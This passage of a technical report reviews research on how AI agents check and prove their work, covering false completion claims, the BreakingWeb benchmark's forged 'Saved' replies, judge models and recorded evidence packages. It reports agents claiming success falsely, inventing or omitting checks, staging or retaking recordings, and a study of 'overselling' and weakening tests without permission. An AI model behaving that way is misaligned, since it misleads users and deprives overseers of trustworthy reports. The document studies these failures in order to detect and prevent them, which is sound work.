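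That is a single anecdote, but larger studies outside the browser have found similar behaviour. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that control a body moving through an environment and must report when they reach a goal. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error in only four episodes, so it isn't inevitable.

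Coding agents also keep working after they have fixed the problem. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that, in its main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct fix. The agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, which is often sensible, since an agent doesn't know that its first fix is correct. But some agents made further edits that broke the fix.

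*Incident-Arena* (2026) studied agents that repair faults in running computer systems. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared themselves finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that waited five minutes or more. The average difference was 20 percentage points. Some of the slower agents had undone their own repairs, for example by raising a connection limit above its allowed maximum after fixing it. This doesn't prove that stopping sooner would have helped, because agents may also keep working when they see signs of trouble. In many other failed runs, the repair was correct but insufficient because the fault had left a backlog or inconsistent records that still needed clearing.

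An agent shouldn't stop at the first sign of success. Once it believes the task is done, it should check the result only by reading it back, and change something only if it finds a specific requirement that the result doesn't meet. Pressing Save again as a final check is another action, and can go wrong like any other.

### Listing what must be visible

VLAA-GUI was designed mainly to prevent the opposite error, stopping too early. At the start, the agent turns the user's request into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen when the task is complete, without specifying the steps to get there. After each step, the agent checks which conditions still lack evidence.

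When every condition appears to hold and the screen is stable, a separate judge reads the original request, the current screen and the recent history. The judge may notice a requirement that the agent left off its list. It must see direct evidence for every condition, including confirmation of any saving, exporting or sending. If it rejects the claim that the task is complete, it tells the agent what is missing.

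In one example, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation changed to red. The agent changed one master slide and declared the task done. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent looked up instructions online, found a second master slide, changed both and declared the task done again. The judge rejected this because the file was still unsaved. The agent then pressed Ctrl+S, and the judge accepted the result.

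Han and colleagues measured what happened to the success rate when they removed the list and the judge together.

| Model and system | Step limit | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Linux | 50 | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Linux | 100 | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Linux | 50 | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Linux | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% |
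| Gemini 3 Flash, Windows | 50 | 51.3% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Windows | 100 | 51.3% | 61.0% |

The checks helped in five of the six settings. They hurt in the other, probably because they use up steps. In a separate test on 60 tasks, adding them to a simpler version of the agent raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3. Under a 50-step limit, an agent may run out of steps while trying to satisfy the judge.

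The effect on false completion was smaller than the design might suggest. Across 361 Linux tasks with the 100-step limit, the number of false claims of success fell from 105 to 91 with Sonnet 4.6, and from 102 to 100 with Gemini 3 Flash. Even with the checks, 91.9% of Sonnet's failed tasks and 86.2% of Gemini's ended with a false claim. (These are shares of failed tasks, not false completion rates.)

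There are two reasons so many false claims survive. The conditions must be visible on screen, so the judge can approve a screen that looks right while the file behind it is wrong. The judge also runs on the same model as the agent, so even with separate instructions, it may well misread a chart that the agent misread.

### How a judge that is often wrong can still help

A simpler approach is to have an outside model look at the final screen. In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 applications built into macOS and gave them to three agents: OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use tool and the open-source UI-TARS. After each run, a judge model saw only the task and the final screenshot. It answered "done" or "not done" with a reason. If the answer was "not done", the agent received the reason and tried once more from where it had stopped.

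The researchers tested five models as judges and compared their answers with human labels. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 73%, depending on the judge and the agent. This is unimpressive, because if an agent fails 60% of its tasks, a judge that always answers "not done" is right 60% of the time. Yet the feedback raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 51%.

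Even a judge this unreliable can help, because the agent gets a second chance at each failed run the judge correctly rejects. If the judge accepts a failed run, the agent stops, as it would have without a judge. If it rejects a successful run, the agent tries again, which wastes time but often leaves the result intact.

The new success rate is

s + (1 − s) × d × r − s × f × b

where s is the original success rate, d the share of failed runs that the judge rejects, r the chance that a retry repairs a failed run, f the share of successful runs that the judge wrongly rejects, and b the chance that a retry breaks a successful one.

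Suppose a retry repairs a quarter of failed runs (r = 0.25) and breaks a tenth of successful ones (b = 0.1), and a judge correctly classifies 70% of each kind (d = 0.7, f = 0.3). These values are invented because the study doesn't report them. The table compares this judge with a coin toss and with retrying every run.

| Rule for retrying | Agent that starts at 40% | Agent that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
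| Never retry | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Retry when the judge rejects the run | 49.3% | 89.1% |
| Retry on a coin toss | 45.5% | 86.8% |
| Retry every run | 51.0% | 83.5% |

For the weak agent, every retry rule does better than never retrying. Using the judge does slightly worse than retrying everything, but it saves effort because it leads to only 54 retries per 100 runs. For the strong agent, the same judge makes results slightly worse, because there are few failures left to fix and a retry can spoil a run that had already succeeded. This fits the study's finding that weaker agents gained the most.

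The example also shows why the 27% is hard to interpret. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than from the judge's ability to recognise a failure. Separating the two would require comparing the judge with random retries and with retries that give no reason. The reasons may well matter, since an agent learns much more from "the file is still unsaved" than from "try again". The example leaves out this benefit because it assumes that every retry has the same chance of working.

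A judge of this quality is therefore useful for prompting a weak agent to look again, provided that a needless retry is safe and uses few resources. Its approval is much less useful. In the example, the judge accepts 18 of the weak agent's 60 failed runs and 28 of its 40 successful ones on the first pass, so about 39% of the runs it approves are failures. When a retry could send a second payment or delete a record, the agent should first read the stored data after a rejection, and act again only if the data shows that something is missing.

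## Testing an agent's checks with pages that mislead it

On an ordinary website most saves succeed, so an agent that never checks them can look as reliable as one that always does. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a page that reports a successful save when nothing was saved. BreakingWeb, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, includes this fault and many others.

### The same task, run twice

BreakingWeb has 519 tasks on seven websites that the researchers host. Five imitate Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking.com and Robinhood, a share-trading service. The other two are a patient portal and a course site for students. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once with a fault. The instruction, the starting data and the definition of success stay the same, so the fault is the only planned difference between the two runs.

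Hosting the sites lets the researchers score the backend state. A program compares the site's data before and after the run and lists every record that the agent created, changed or deleted. It then calculates

score = (weighted share of the required changes made) − (penalties for unwanted changes)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. According to the project's documentation, published under the earlier name *PrimBench*, each penalty is between 0.10 and 0.30. In the task of marking five invoice emails as read, an agent that marks four scores 0.8. One that marks all five and an unrelated email scores 0.85 at the default penalty. Both fail, because a pass requires a score of 1 with no penalties.

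The program also matches each required change to exactly one record, so it detects duplicates, which some benchmarks miss. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. After an error message, the agent sent the payments again without checking whether the first one had gone through, and one coworker got $400. The benchmark's scorer missed this because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

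### Where the faults go

Yin and colleagues insert faults at four layers of the website.

| Layer | When the fault acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seed: the site's initial content | Once, before the page loads | Products that closely resemble the right one; a phishing email |
| Server: the structure of the stored data | Once, after the initial content is in place | Scrambled timestamps; a missing label that the task relies on |
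| Network: requests and replies | Whenever the page sends a matching request | An error that clears after two attempts; a forged success; an out-of-date reply |
| Client: the page in the browser | While the agent uses the page | A button that ignores the first click; an almost invisible overlay |

No single layer can reproduce all of these faults. An error simulated inside the page lacks the timing of a real network, and software that intercepts network traffic can't hide a button. About 60% of the tasks use one layer, and the rest combine two or three. Seed and network faults make up more than four-fifths of the total.

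### Five rules for a fair fault

A fault has to satisfy five rules. It must be:

- **Deterministic.** The same starting number always produces the same fault, so anyone can repeat the test.
- **Detectable.** The agent can find evidence of the problem in the page's structure, in the server's response code or by reading a form back.
- **Recoverable.** A competent user can get round the problem with a limited number of extra actions.
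- **Focused.** Recovery depends mainly on one of seven behaviours, such as waiting, backtracking or checking a result.
- **Realistic.** It resembles something that goes wrong on real websites.

When testing an agent's checks, it matters most that the agent can detect the fault and recover from it. If nothing reveals the fault, an agent can pass only by luck. If no agent can work around the fault, they all fail, and the test can't distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

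In one task, the user asks for the cheapest item in the Electronics category, a $7.99 charging cable. The network layer drops the agent's first two attempts to add an item to the cart but reports that both worked. The task satisfies the two rules because the cart shows that the item is missing and the third attempt succeeds.

A second fault in the same task is harder to justify. It adds three similar cables, also at $7.99, but the benchmark accepts only the original, even though choosing any of the four would follow the instruction. At least two annotators reviewed each fault, but some of the failures in the results may still be due to mistakes in the benchmark.

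### How six agents did

The six main agents used browser-use, an open-source library that gives a model the page as text. They had instructions to "verify the task is actually complete" before finishing.

| Agent | Passed on the normal site | Passed with a fault | False completion rate with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
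| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The faults lowered the pass rate by 22.9 points on average. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When Yin and colleagues ran 140 of the tasks three times with the two Claude models, the average drops were 27.1 and 27.6 points and varied little between repeats.

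The last column gives the false completion rate, which is a share of the runs that the agent declared finished, although the researchers label it "FPR", for false positive rate.

Yin and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. In 75% of those they classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing, which they call a "belief failure". In another 18%, the agent made the required changes but also changed something it should have left alone. In most of the remaining 7%, the agent kept repeating an action.

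The 75% figure excludes 250 of the 2,091 failed runs. Most of those 250 ended without a completion claim, and including them all lowers the share of belief failures to 66%. Judging by the pass rates, all 250 came from the two Claude models, and belief failures make up less than half of those models' failures. The Claude models were slow. Sonnet 4.6's median run took over 11 minutes, and time limits ranged from 10 to 20 minutes depending on the model, so many of its unfinished runs may have run out of time.

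The sorting rules also can't show that an agent in a "belief failure" run actually believed it had succeeded. They look for a completion action and a missing change, so an agent that finished with "I couldn't save this" would count too, unless it used a separate action for impossible tasks. To find the runs in which an agent was misled by a false success, the rules search its final reasoning for words such as "saved" and "added", but this search also matches "not saved". Yin and colleagues accept that this search is fragile and rely on the combined count of belief failures instead.

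### Forged success messages

The forged success is the fault that most directly tests whether an agent checks its work. When the page sends a save request, software in front of the server blocks it and replies with a 200 (OK) status and data that looks like a normal result. In one version, the reply also makes the page show a "Saved" banner. After a set number of forged replies, the software lets requests through as usual.

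This group of faults accounted for 504 of the six agents' 3,114 runs with a fault. The agents failed 70% of those 504 runs, with individual rates ranging from 62% to 94%. The overall rate was only slightly higher than the 67% failure rate for runs with other faults.

Two smaller comparisons give better evidence that forged successes are especially hard. Pass rates fell by 51.5 points on a set of tasks where the only fault was silently dropped requests, and by 4.8 points on a set where the only fault was similar-looking records. The sets contained different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers then tested three agents with zero to three forged replies, and each additional forged reply lowered every agent's pass rate.

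One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs shows how the failure happens. The task was to return an item on the Amazon copy.

1. The agent submitted the return.
2. The network layer intercepted the request and sent back a forged success. The store's server never received the return.
3. The agent declared the run finished at step 5, without looking at the order's status.
4. The scoring program found no return in the store's data and gave the run 0. On the normal site, the same agent had scored 1.

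A readback would have caught this. After submitting the return, the agent could have opened the order from the order history and looked for the return there. Finding none, it could have resubmitted the form and checked again, since it had 35 of its 40 actions left.

One readback isn't always enough. In the charging-cable task, the agent has to find the cart empty twice before the third attempt works. BreakingWeb also has faults that return old data for the first few reads, so a successful save looks like a failed one. *AgentFaultBench* includes a forged check, where the agent receives false proof that a verification ran.

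Yin and colleagues suggest that agents should reread the site's state before finishing, but they didn't test an agent that had to do so. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of how software interfaces affect agents, suggests that this check would miss many errors. It found 581 runs in which an agent reported completion but the saved file was wrong. In 416 of them, the agent had independently read the file back and still missed the error. The study counted only errors that got through, so it doesn't show how many errors agents caught by rereading their files.

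### Agents that see only screenshots

Yin and colleagues also ran tests in which they gave three of the models only screenshots. The best of these agents, which used Opus 4.7, passed 33.7% of the tasks on the normal sites and 15.8% when the sites had a fault.

They also failed differently, getting stuck in 57% of their classified failures, nearly always by repeating the same action at least five times in a row. They declared the task finished in only 38–51% of their runs with a fault, and 65–94% of the runs they declared finished had failed. GPT-5.4 was an exception because two-thirds of its failures were belief failures. The other two need to get better at operating the page before better checking can help them much.

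The setup may have made this worse. The text-reading agents received an error message when an action failed, and the screenshot agents didn't. A fault also counts as detectable if it appears only in the page's structure, which a screenshot agent can't read.

Which agent copes better with a faulty page depends on the fault, and probably on the rest of the agent's design. Screenshots do not make agents more fragile in general. *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tests agents on cluttered and altered interfaces, found that visual disturbances cut the success of Claude's screenshot-based agent by 6.6% in relative terms, and that of browser-use, which had both screenshots and the page's structure, by 41.4%.

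### People on the same tasks

The researchers had people attempt 140 of the tasks to check that competent users could recover from the faults. Different people did the normal and faulty versions of each task, so nobody could learn from the normal one. Each person then immediately repeated the same version.

| | Normal site | With a fault | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 points |
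| Immediate repeat | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 points |

Yin and colleagues find that the agents' drops are three to five times larger than those of people on their second attempt. This comparison favors the people, who had already met the fault once, while the agents started with no memory of the task. Compared with people's first attempts, the agents' drops are about two to three times larger.

The human figures are also imprecise. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly zero to 20 points for the 10-point drop. When a second group of people repeated some of the tasks, the two groups agreed on success or failure only 68.6% of the time.

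The gap is much clearer for faults that mainly require checking. People passed 85% of these tasks on their first attempt, while the best agent passed 40.8%. Only about 20 of the tasks given to people were of this kind, but a 44-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap suggests that most of these faults are fair tests, and that the agents missed problems an ordinary user would notice.

### What the rates say about ordinary sites

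Yin and colleagues put a fault in every run and designed it to interfere with that particular task, so their finding that agents were wrong in 54–85% of their claims to have finished doesn't apply to errands on ordinary sites. The mix of faults also affects the result. Without the three largest groups of faults, the average drop for each agent is between 10 and 19 points.

A better guide would be the false completion rate on the unmodified sites, but the researchers don't report it. It is possible to estimate it for four of the agents. With faults, the two Gemini models and the two GPT models declared at least 99% of their runs finished. If they did the same on the normal sites, their false completion rates there were close to their failure rates:

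- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 28%
- Gemini 3 Flash: 37%
- GPT-5.4: 39%
- GPT-5.4 mini: 67%

The Claude models left too many runs unfinished for this estimate to work.

By these estimates, a large share of the false claims are not caused by the faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of false claims roughly doubles when the site misleads it, but more than a quarter of its claims were probably false already. According to *AgentHeal* (2026), faults also widened the gap between claimed and actual success in StressWeb, another benchmark with paired runs. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents control robots without any inserted faults, 26% of Claude Code's completion claims were false.

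No one knows how often real sites produce something like a forged success, but they do return misleading replies. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) found that a sizeable share of 200 responses from real websites contained block pages, empty shells or only part of the expected content. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on real online data services, and 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried a different query in only 11 of the 94, and never recovered the missing data. But both studies are about reading data, and saves that silently fail may be much rarer.

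The models are also no longer the newest. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and there don't seem to be any published BreakingWeb results for its successors.

### Running the test on another site

One save request and one forged reply are enough for a first test, rather than all 519 tasks, as long as something other than the page reads the stored data afterwards. If the developer can't modify the site, they can insert the fault as *WAREX* (2025) does, by placing a proxy between the browser and the server to rewrite the replies. To forge a success, the proxy must also keep the request from reaching the server, because otherwise the save goes through and the agent has no failure to find.

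The normal runs are as necessary as the faulty ones. If every test contains a dropped request, an agent can pass by submitting everything three times. On the normal site, this creates duplicates, which a scorer that penalises unwanted changes will catch.

When a page saves only on the third attempt, an agent running an errand for a user passes the test if it keeps trying until the save works, but a coding agent testing its own page should report the failed attempts as a bug.

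## Recording a session so that someone else can check it

An agent that has checked its own work still has to convince people who didn't watch the run. It can give them an evidence package, which contains the screenshots, video, logs and other files that show what happened. Coding agents do this most often because they usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the project.

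The makers of recording tools say such packages make review quicker. *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (2026) found no significant difference in time to merge between pull requests with images or videos and similar ones without them. Comments on pull requests with visuals were about 1.5 times as likely to concern the visuals, so pictures may help reviewers catch visual problems. AI agents added visuals to 18.3% of their pull requests, but 55.3% of those files were SVGs, a format common for icons and diagrams, and it is unclear whether they showed the change.

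### The procedure in order

1. Fix the claim. "The login form works" is too vague to check. "A registered user can log in and is still logged in after a reload" tells the agent what to do and the viewer what to look for. In *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* (2026), a developer describes naming the workflows that matter for each change before the agent starts.
2. Record the starting state. This includes the code version, the web address, the browser, the window size, the account and any relevant stored data. For a repair, the agent should also record the bug in the old version, which people often leave out of pull requests.
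3. Start the recorder before the first relevant action. Some commands start later than they appear to. In agent-browser, a command-line tool from the company Vercel, a recording command that includes a web address loads the page first and records afterwards, so the video misses any fault during loading.
4. Act at a pace that a person can follow. Instructions for agent-browser on skills.sh, a site that distributes such files, ask for a pause of one or two seconds between actions. Pauses can hide bugs that appear only when someone clicks quickly, so those need a separate recording at full speed.
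5. Read the result back while the recorder is still running.
6. Capture errors. The agent should save the console and server logs for the whole session, even if it saw nothing wrong.
7. Stop the recorder, including when the run fails. If a user cancels a conversation in Warp, a terminal program with built-in agents, the software discards the recording. A run that went badly enough for someone to stop it therefore leaves no video.
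8. Label the files. A template on SkillsMP, a marketplace for agent instructions, has three lines: the code version, the address tested and what the evidence proves.
9. Hand over the package, along with the number of attempts and a list of what the agent didn't test.

### What each kind of record keeps

| Record | Preserves | Loses | Storage | Effort to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Exact appearance at one moment | Everything before and after; anything off screen | Small | Seconds |
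| Video | Order, timing, flicker, unexpected pop-ups | Page structure, requests and replies | Large | As long as the video lasts |
| Action log | What the agent did, and when | How the page responded | Very small | Low; easy to search |
| Page snapshots | Text and structure before and after each action | Anything that came and went between snapshots | Small to medium | Needs a viewer or a script |
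| Console and network logs | Script errors, requests, server replies | What the user saw | Small, or large with full replies | Needs technical knowledge |
| Replayable trace | Most of the above, matched in time | Some moving or changing content | Medium | Needs a viewer and some practice |

The storage ratings for screenshots, traces and videos come from the guide to Playwright's *Tracing* commands, and the others are rough estimates.

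The main argument for video is that a bad interface can look finished in a screenshot. Forestwalk, a software company, complains in its post *Coding Agents Gotta Attach Demo Videos* that coding agents produce screens that look plausible but are full of flicker, confusing steps and needless animation. It has its agents attach a video to every change that affects users, but still expects people to try the larger changes themselves.

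A video can miss flicker too if it has too few frames. The *Video Recording* documentation for agent-browser gives a default of 30 frames per second and suggests lower rates for long sessions. At 10 frames per second, an error panel that appears for a twentieth of a second has a 50% chance of being in the file. A high frame rate doesn't guarantee many distinct pictures, because the tool repeats the last one until the page redraws. When the recording stops, the tool reports the number of frames in the file and the number of distinct frames it received, and the second number is more informative.

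Watching a video is slow, so agent-browser can also produce a contact sheet, a single image with up to 100 timestamped frames from the video. By default, it adds a frame when at least 5% of the pixels change. An error message under a login form might cover 300 by 20 pixels, which is only 0.65% of a 1,280 by 720 window. That change wouldn't add a frame on its own, so someone who relies on the contact sheet could miss the error. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would capture this message, but would also fill the sheet faster.

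### Inside a replayable trace

A replayable trace is a file that a viewer program can use to rebuild the page at each step of a run. According to Playwright's *Trace viewer* documentation, Playwright saves up to three page snapshots for an action such as a click on "Log in": one when the script calls the action, one at the moment of the click and one afterwards. The middle snapshot highlights the element and the exact point of the click. The snapshots are copies of the page's structure, so the reader can inspect the button or search for hidden text.

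The trace also contains a film strip of the session, the console messages, the browser type and window size, and every network request with its headers and contents. Selecting an action filters the console and network logs to that action, which makes it fairly easy to see which request a click caused and what the server replied.

The guide to Playwright's *Tracing* tools for agents gives the example of an agent investigating a broken checkout. The agent fills in a name, an address and a postcode, then presses the button, and the page displays "Payment processing failed". A video would show only this much, but the trace also includes a console error showing that the server rejected the payment because it had received no card number.

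Some dynamic content may not replay perfectly in a rebuilt page, according to the Playwright guide. Recent versions of Playwright can save a screenshot and the accessibility tree with every action, according to its *Release notes*. WebdriverIO, another browser-testing tool, lets the reader switch between the rebuilt page and the recorded video.

A trace may also leave out what the script checked. According to Playwright's API reference for *Tracing*, a recording started directly from a script contains the browser's operations and network activity but not the test's assertions, such as "the heading should read Welcome". Recordings made with Playwright's own test runner include them.

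The usual settings are also wrong for this purpose, because developers mostly use traces to debug failures. Playwright recommends against tracing every test because it slows the tests down. One common setting records only when a failed test is retried, and another deletes the traces of successful tests. Neither setting keeps a trace of a repair that works the first time, so the agent has to turn tracing on for the run it wants to show.

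### Tools that record an agent's work

The descriptions below come from the tools' makers. They show what each tool offers but do not show that its recordings are reliable or that reviewers judge them correctly.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, added recordings to its cloud agents in February 2026. Each agent works on its own virtual machine and, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announcement, produces pull requests with videos, screenshots and logs. Nelle and Robbins describe one example in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, where an agent added links to a page of plugins and then recorded itself clicking each component to check where the links led. A reviewer who doubts the video can take over the agent's desktop and try the software, which gives better evidence than the video does.

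Warp's agents also work in an isolated environment, and Warp edits their videos before anyone sees them. According to Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, the software cuts the time the agent spent thinking, idle or waiting for the network, then adds labels for key presses and ripples for clicks. If the editing fails, Warp uploads the original. A recording stops after 10 minutes or at 1 GiB. One of Cursor's agents spent 45 minutes testing a documentation site, and a session that long would need several recordings in Warp.

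ProofShot is an open-source tool built on agent-browser. One command opens the browser and starts recording. The agent then runs its test, and a second command stops the recording and collects the files in a folder. The folder contains the video, screenshots, a timeline of actions, the console and server logs, a written summary, and a web page that plays the video alongside the logs. In a post copied on HN Showcase, its developer says that ProofShot isn't a testing framework and that the agent doesn't decide whether the test passed. But the agent still chooses what to click and when to take a screenshot, so the record can end up showing only what works.

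The command "shot-scraper video" instead records a browser following a script written in advance. Simon Willison (2026) built it so that coding agents could demonstrate their work, as he explains in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*. The agent writes the script, called a storyboard, as a text file that lists scenes and the clicks, typing and pauses in each. In his example, GPT-5.5 read the command's help text and wrote the whole storyboard for a demo of a feature that inserts pasted rows into a database.

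### Choices that change what a viewer can conclude

A storyboard produces a staged demonstration, recorded after the work is done. Playwright's "agentic video receipts" are staged too. This is often fine for a coding agent, because the reviewer wants to know whether the page works now and doesn't need to see the agent's earlier mistakes. Anyone can also run the script again on a later version. An errand agent can't repeat a purchase just to film it, so it needs a recording of the original purchase.

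Staging gives the agent a lot of control over what the viewer sees. According to shot-scraper's *Recording videos* documentation, a storyboard can run commands and rewrite the page during filming, and one example replaces the page's main heading. Such changes can be innocent. Willison's storyboard replaces the browser's clipboard with a simple imitation, presumably so that copying works reliably during filming. But the "Copied" message in the video then doesn't show that copying works with the browser's real clipboard. A reviewer should therefore get the storyboard with the video.

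The agent may also have recorded different code from the code it submitted. In the plugin example from Nelle and Robbins, a switch kept the new page hidden. The agent bypassed the switch for its test, restored it before submitting the change, and also resolved conflicts with other people's code. The video therefore doesn't show that the page opens with the switch back in place. Recording again after the last edit would show whether it does.

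Retakes are harder to spot. Suppose a login form fails on one attempt in five. A single recording has an 80% chance of showing a success. If the agent may record up to three times and submit the best result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, although the form is no more reliable. The package should therefore include the number of attempts.

Cutting idle time makes a video quicker to watch, but removes evidence of how fast the page responds. If a page takes 12 seconds to save a note, the save looks instant in the cut version, and any flicker during the wait is lost. Warp says it tracks each "successful" interaction and keeps only the periods of real interaction. If it chooses those periods from the list of successful interactions, a button that didn't respond to the first three clicks could look as though it worked immediately. The agent can avoid this problem by also handing over the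 uncut recording, or at least a log with the time of each action.

Click markers are useful because browser recordings often omit the mouse pointer. They show where the agent clicked, but not whether the page responded. The cursor that agent-browser draws also appears in any screenshot taken during the recording, so comparing one with a clean reference image may show a difference that users would never see.

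Captions are less trustworthy because the agent writes them. In Playwright's example of a video receipt, an agent applies a coupon to a shopping cart. The script checks that the discount label contains "20%" but doesn't check the total, yet it displays the caption "Coupon applied, discount reflected in total".

A recording also covers only one screen size and one account at a time. The default window in shot-scraper is 1,280 by 720 pixels, so a recording at that size doesn't show how the page looks on a phone. Willison's demonstration ran with administrator access, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary user can insert rows, or whether the site stops users without permission. The agent doesn't need to record every combination, but it should record a feature with restricted access using one account that has permission and one that doesn't.

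### Passwords and personal data

A trace of a login can expose the password because its network log includes the contents of the request, whereas a video usually shows only the dots in the password field. The trace may also hold the session cookie, a code that identifies the user on later requests, and anyone who copies the cookie may be able to act as that user until it expires. For this reason, Currents, which sells a dashboard for test results, warns about traces that start before the login. Playwright's *Setting up CI* page tells developers to treat traces and console logs as carefully as the secrets inside them, and to encrypt the files or use only trusted storage.

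Some tools remove secrets automatically. Cypress, a browser-testing company, describes one such feature in *Test Replay now redacts sensitive network data before upload*. The software deletes values that look like credentials from the network log on the user's machine, and keeps the timing and status codes that a developer needs for debugging. It would probably leave a customer's home address in a server reply, because an address isn't a credential.

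Sensitive information is harder to remove from screenshots and videos than from text. Augur, a toolkit for packaging agent recordings, marks each package to show whether it has applied its redaction rules. But it doesn't mask screenshots automatically or inspect videos, so a package marked "applied: true" can still show a credit card number. Warp replaces typed text with "typing…" in the labels it adds to a video, but this doesn't hide an email address shown on the page.

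Where the files are stored affects who can see them. Cursor can embed an agent's screenshots and videos in a GitHub pull request if the user turns this on. According to Cursor's *Capabilities* page, GitHub needs public addresses for such images, so Cursor gives each file a long address that nobody could guess, but anyone who has the address can open the file without logging in. ProofShot by default uploads its files to a separate branch of the project's code repository. On a public project, everyone can read them there, and deleting a file later doesn't remove it from the repository's history.

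A coding agent can best protect private data by recording its session in a test account with invented data. An errand agent can't do this because it works in its user's real account. It should keep the full recording private and share only what is needed to support its claim, such as a cropped screenshot of the order number and status.

### Example: a repaired login form

Suppose a coding agent has fixed the login form of a note-taking site. Before the fix, a user who entered the right password saw the dashboard, but reloading the page brought back the login form. The page showed the dashboard as soon as the server accepted the password, but the browser rejected the session cookie because the server had set it incorrectly. The agent claims that a registered user can now log in and stay logged in after a reload, and that the form still rejects a wrong password.

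| File | Contents | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| claim.md | The claim, code version, address, browser, window size, account, number of attempts and untested cases | The other files belong to this version |
| before.webm | Old version: login, dashboard, reload, login form | The bug existed, and these steps reproduce it |
| after.webm | New version: the same steps, uncut, with the dashboard still there after the reload | The repair works for this account |
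| after-trace.zip | The login request, the server's reply, and the cookie in the request after the reload | The browser kept the cookie, and the server accepted it |
| sessions.txt | The server's list of active sessions before and after the login | The login created one session, for the right user |
| refusals.webm and refusals-trace.zip | The failure cases in the next table | The form still keeps other people out |
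| phone.png | The form in a window 390 pixels wide | The form fits on a phone |
| console.log and server.log | All messages from the session | The recorded steps caused no logged errors |
| login-test.ts | The script for all the steps | Anyone can repeat the test |

Showing that the form refuses a wrong password matters most, because a recording of only a successful login would look the same if the form accepted any password. A sample script in agent-browser's documentation has this weakness. It records a login with the right password, waits for the dashboard and stops, without trying a wrong password or reloading the page.

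| Failure case | What the recording must show | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Right email address, wrong password | An error message; opening the dashboard's address directly still leads to the login form | The server creates a session before it checks the password |
| Unknown email address | The same message as for a wrong password | The form reveals who has an account |
| Empty fields | A message beside the fields and no new session | The server accepts a blank password |
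| Server error during login | A clear message and a form that still works | An endless spinner, or a dashboard with no session behind it |
| Visit to the dashboard without logging in | The login form | The dashboard no longer checks for a session |
| Logout, then a reload | The login form | The repaired cookie survives the logout |

The last case is easy to forget because nothing in the original bug report would lead the agent to check it. A repair that makes the browser keep a cookie can also make it keep the cookie too long.

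The agent has to show the login, so it can't keep the password out of the trace by starting the recording afterwards. Instead, it should create an account on a test server for this test alone, with a password used nowhere else. After recording, and before uploading anything, it should delete the account and end its sessions. The password and cookie in the trace are then useless to anyone who finds them, and the reviewer can still see every request.

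## Keeping the agent from writing its own evidence

In the login-form example, the agent writes the file that records how many attempts it made. If it made three attempts and writes "1", a reviewer may have no way to notice. Anything in an evidence package that the agent can write or edit is another claim by the agent, so independent evidence has to come from a record that the agent can't change.

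### Four kinds of false report

Suppose a coding agent has to test whether a note's new title survives a reload, and the title is lost. The agent could still report success for any of four reasons.

| Fault | What happened in the run | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It reloaded the page and misread the old title as the new one | "I reloaded the page and the new title was there" |
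| Unchecked certainty | It saw a "Saved" message and never reloaded | "The new title persists" |
| Omitted error | It reloaded, saw the old title and left this out | "Saving works" |
| Invented check | It never reloaded | "I reloaded the page and the new title was there" |

An honest mistake and an invented check produce the same sentence in a report, so a reader needs a log of the agent's actions to tell them apart. Different faults also need different remedies. A second look at the screenshot can correct a misreading, and a required readback can catch a claim the agent was sure of but hadn't checked. If the software attaches every error message to the report, the agent can't leave one out. A reader can find an invented check only by comparing the report with a record the agent didn't write.

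### How often agents misreport real work

Most published rates combine these faults. The false completion rates in earlier sections, such as 19% on desktop tasks and 54–85% on websites with deliberate faults, include every false claim of success, whatever its cause.

In a study posted to an online forum in 2026, researchers tried to isolate the worst cases in real use. They examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from their own organisation and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. They used a judge model, Claude Opus 5, to check each session for two behaviours. "Overselling" means telling the user that the work is more complete or better checked than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion" means weakening a test or review without permission.

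The judge marked a case as severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production. Honest mistakes were not supposed to count as blatant. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against the verdict in each severe case and could overturn it.

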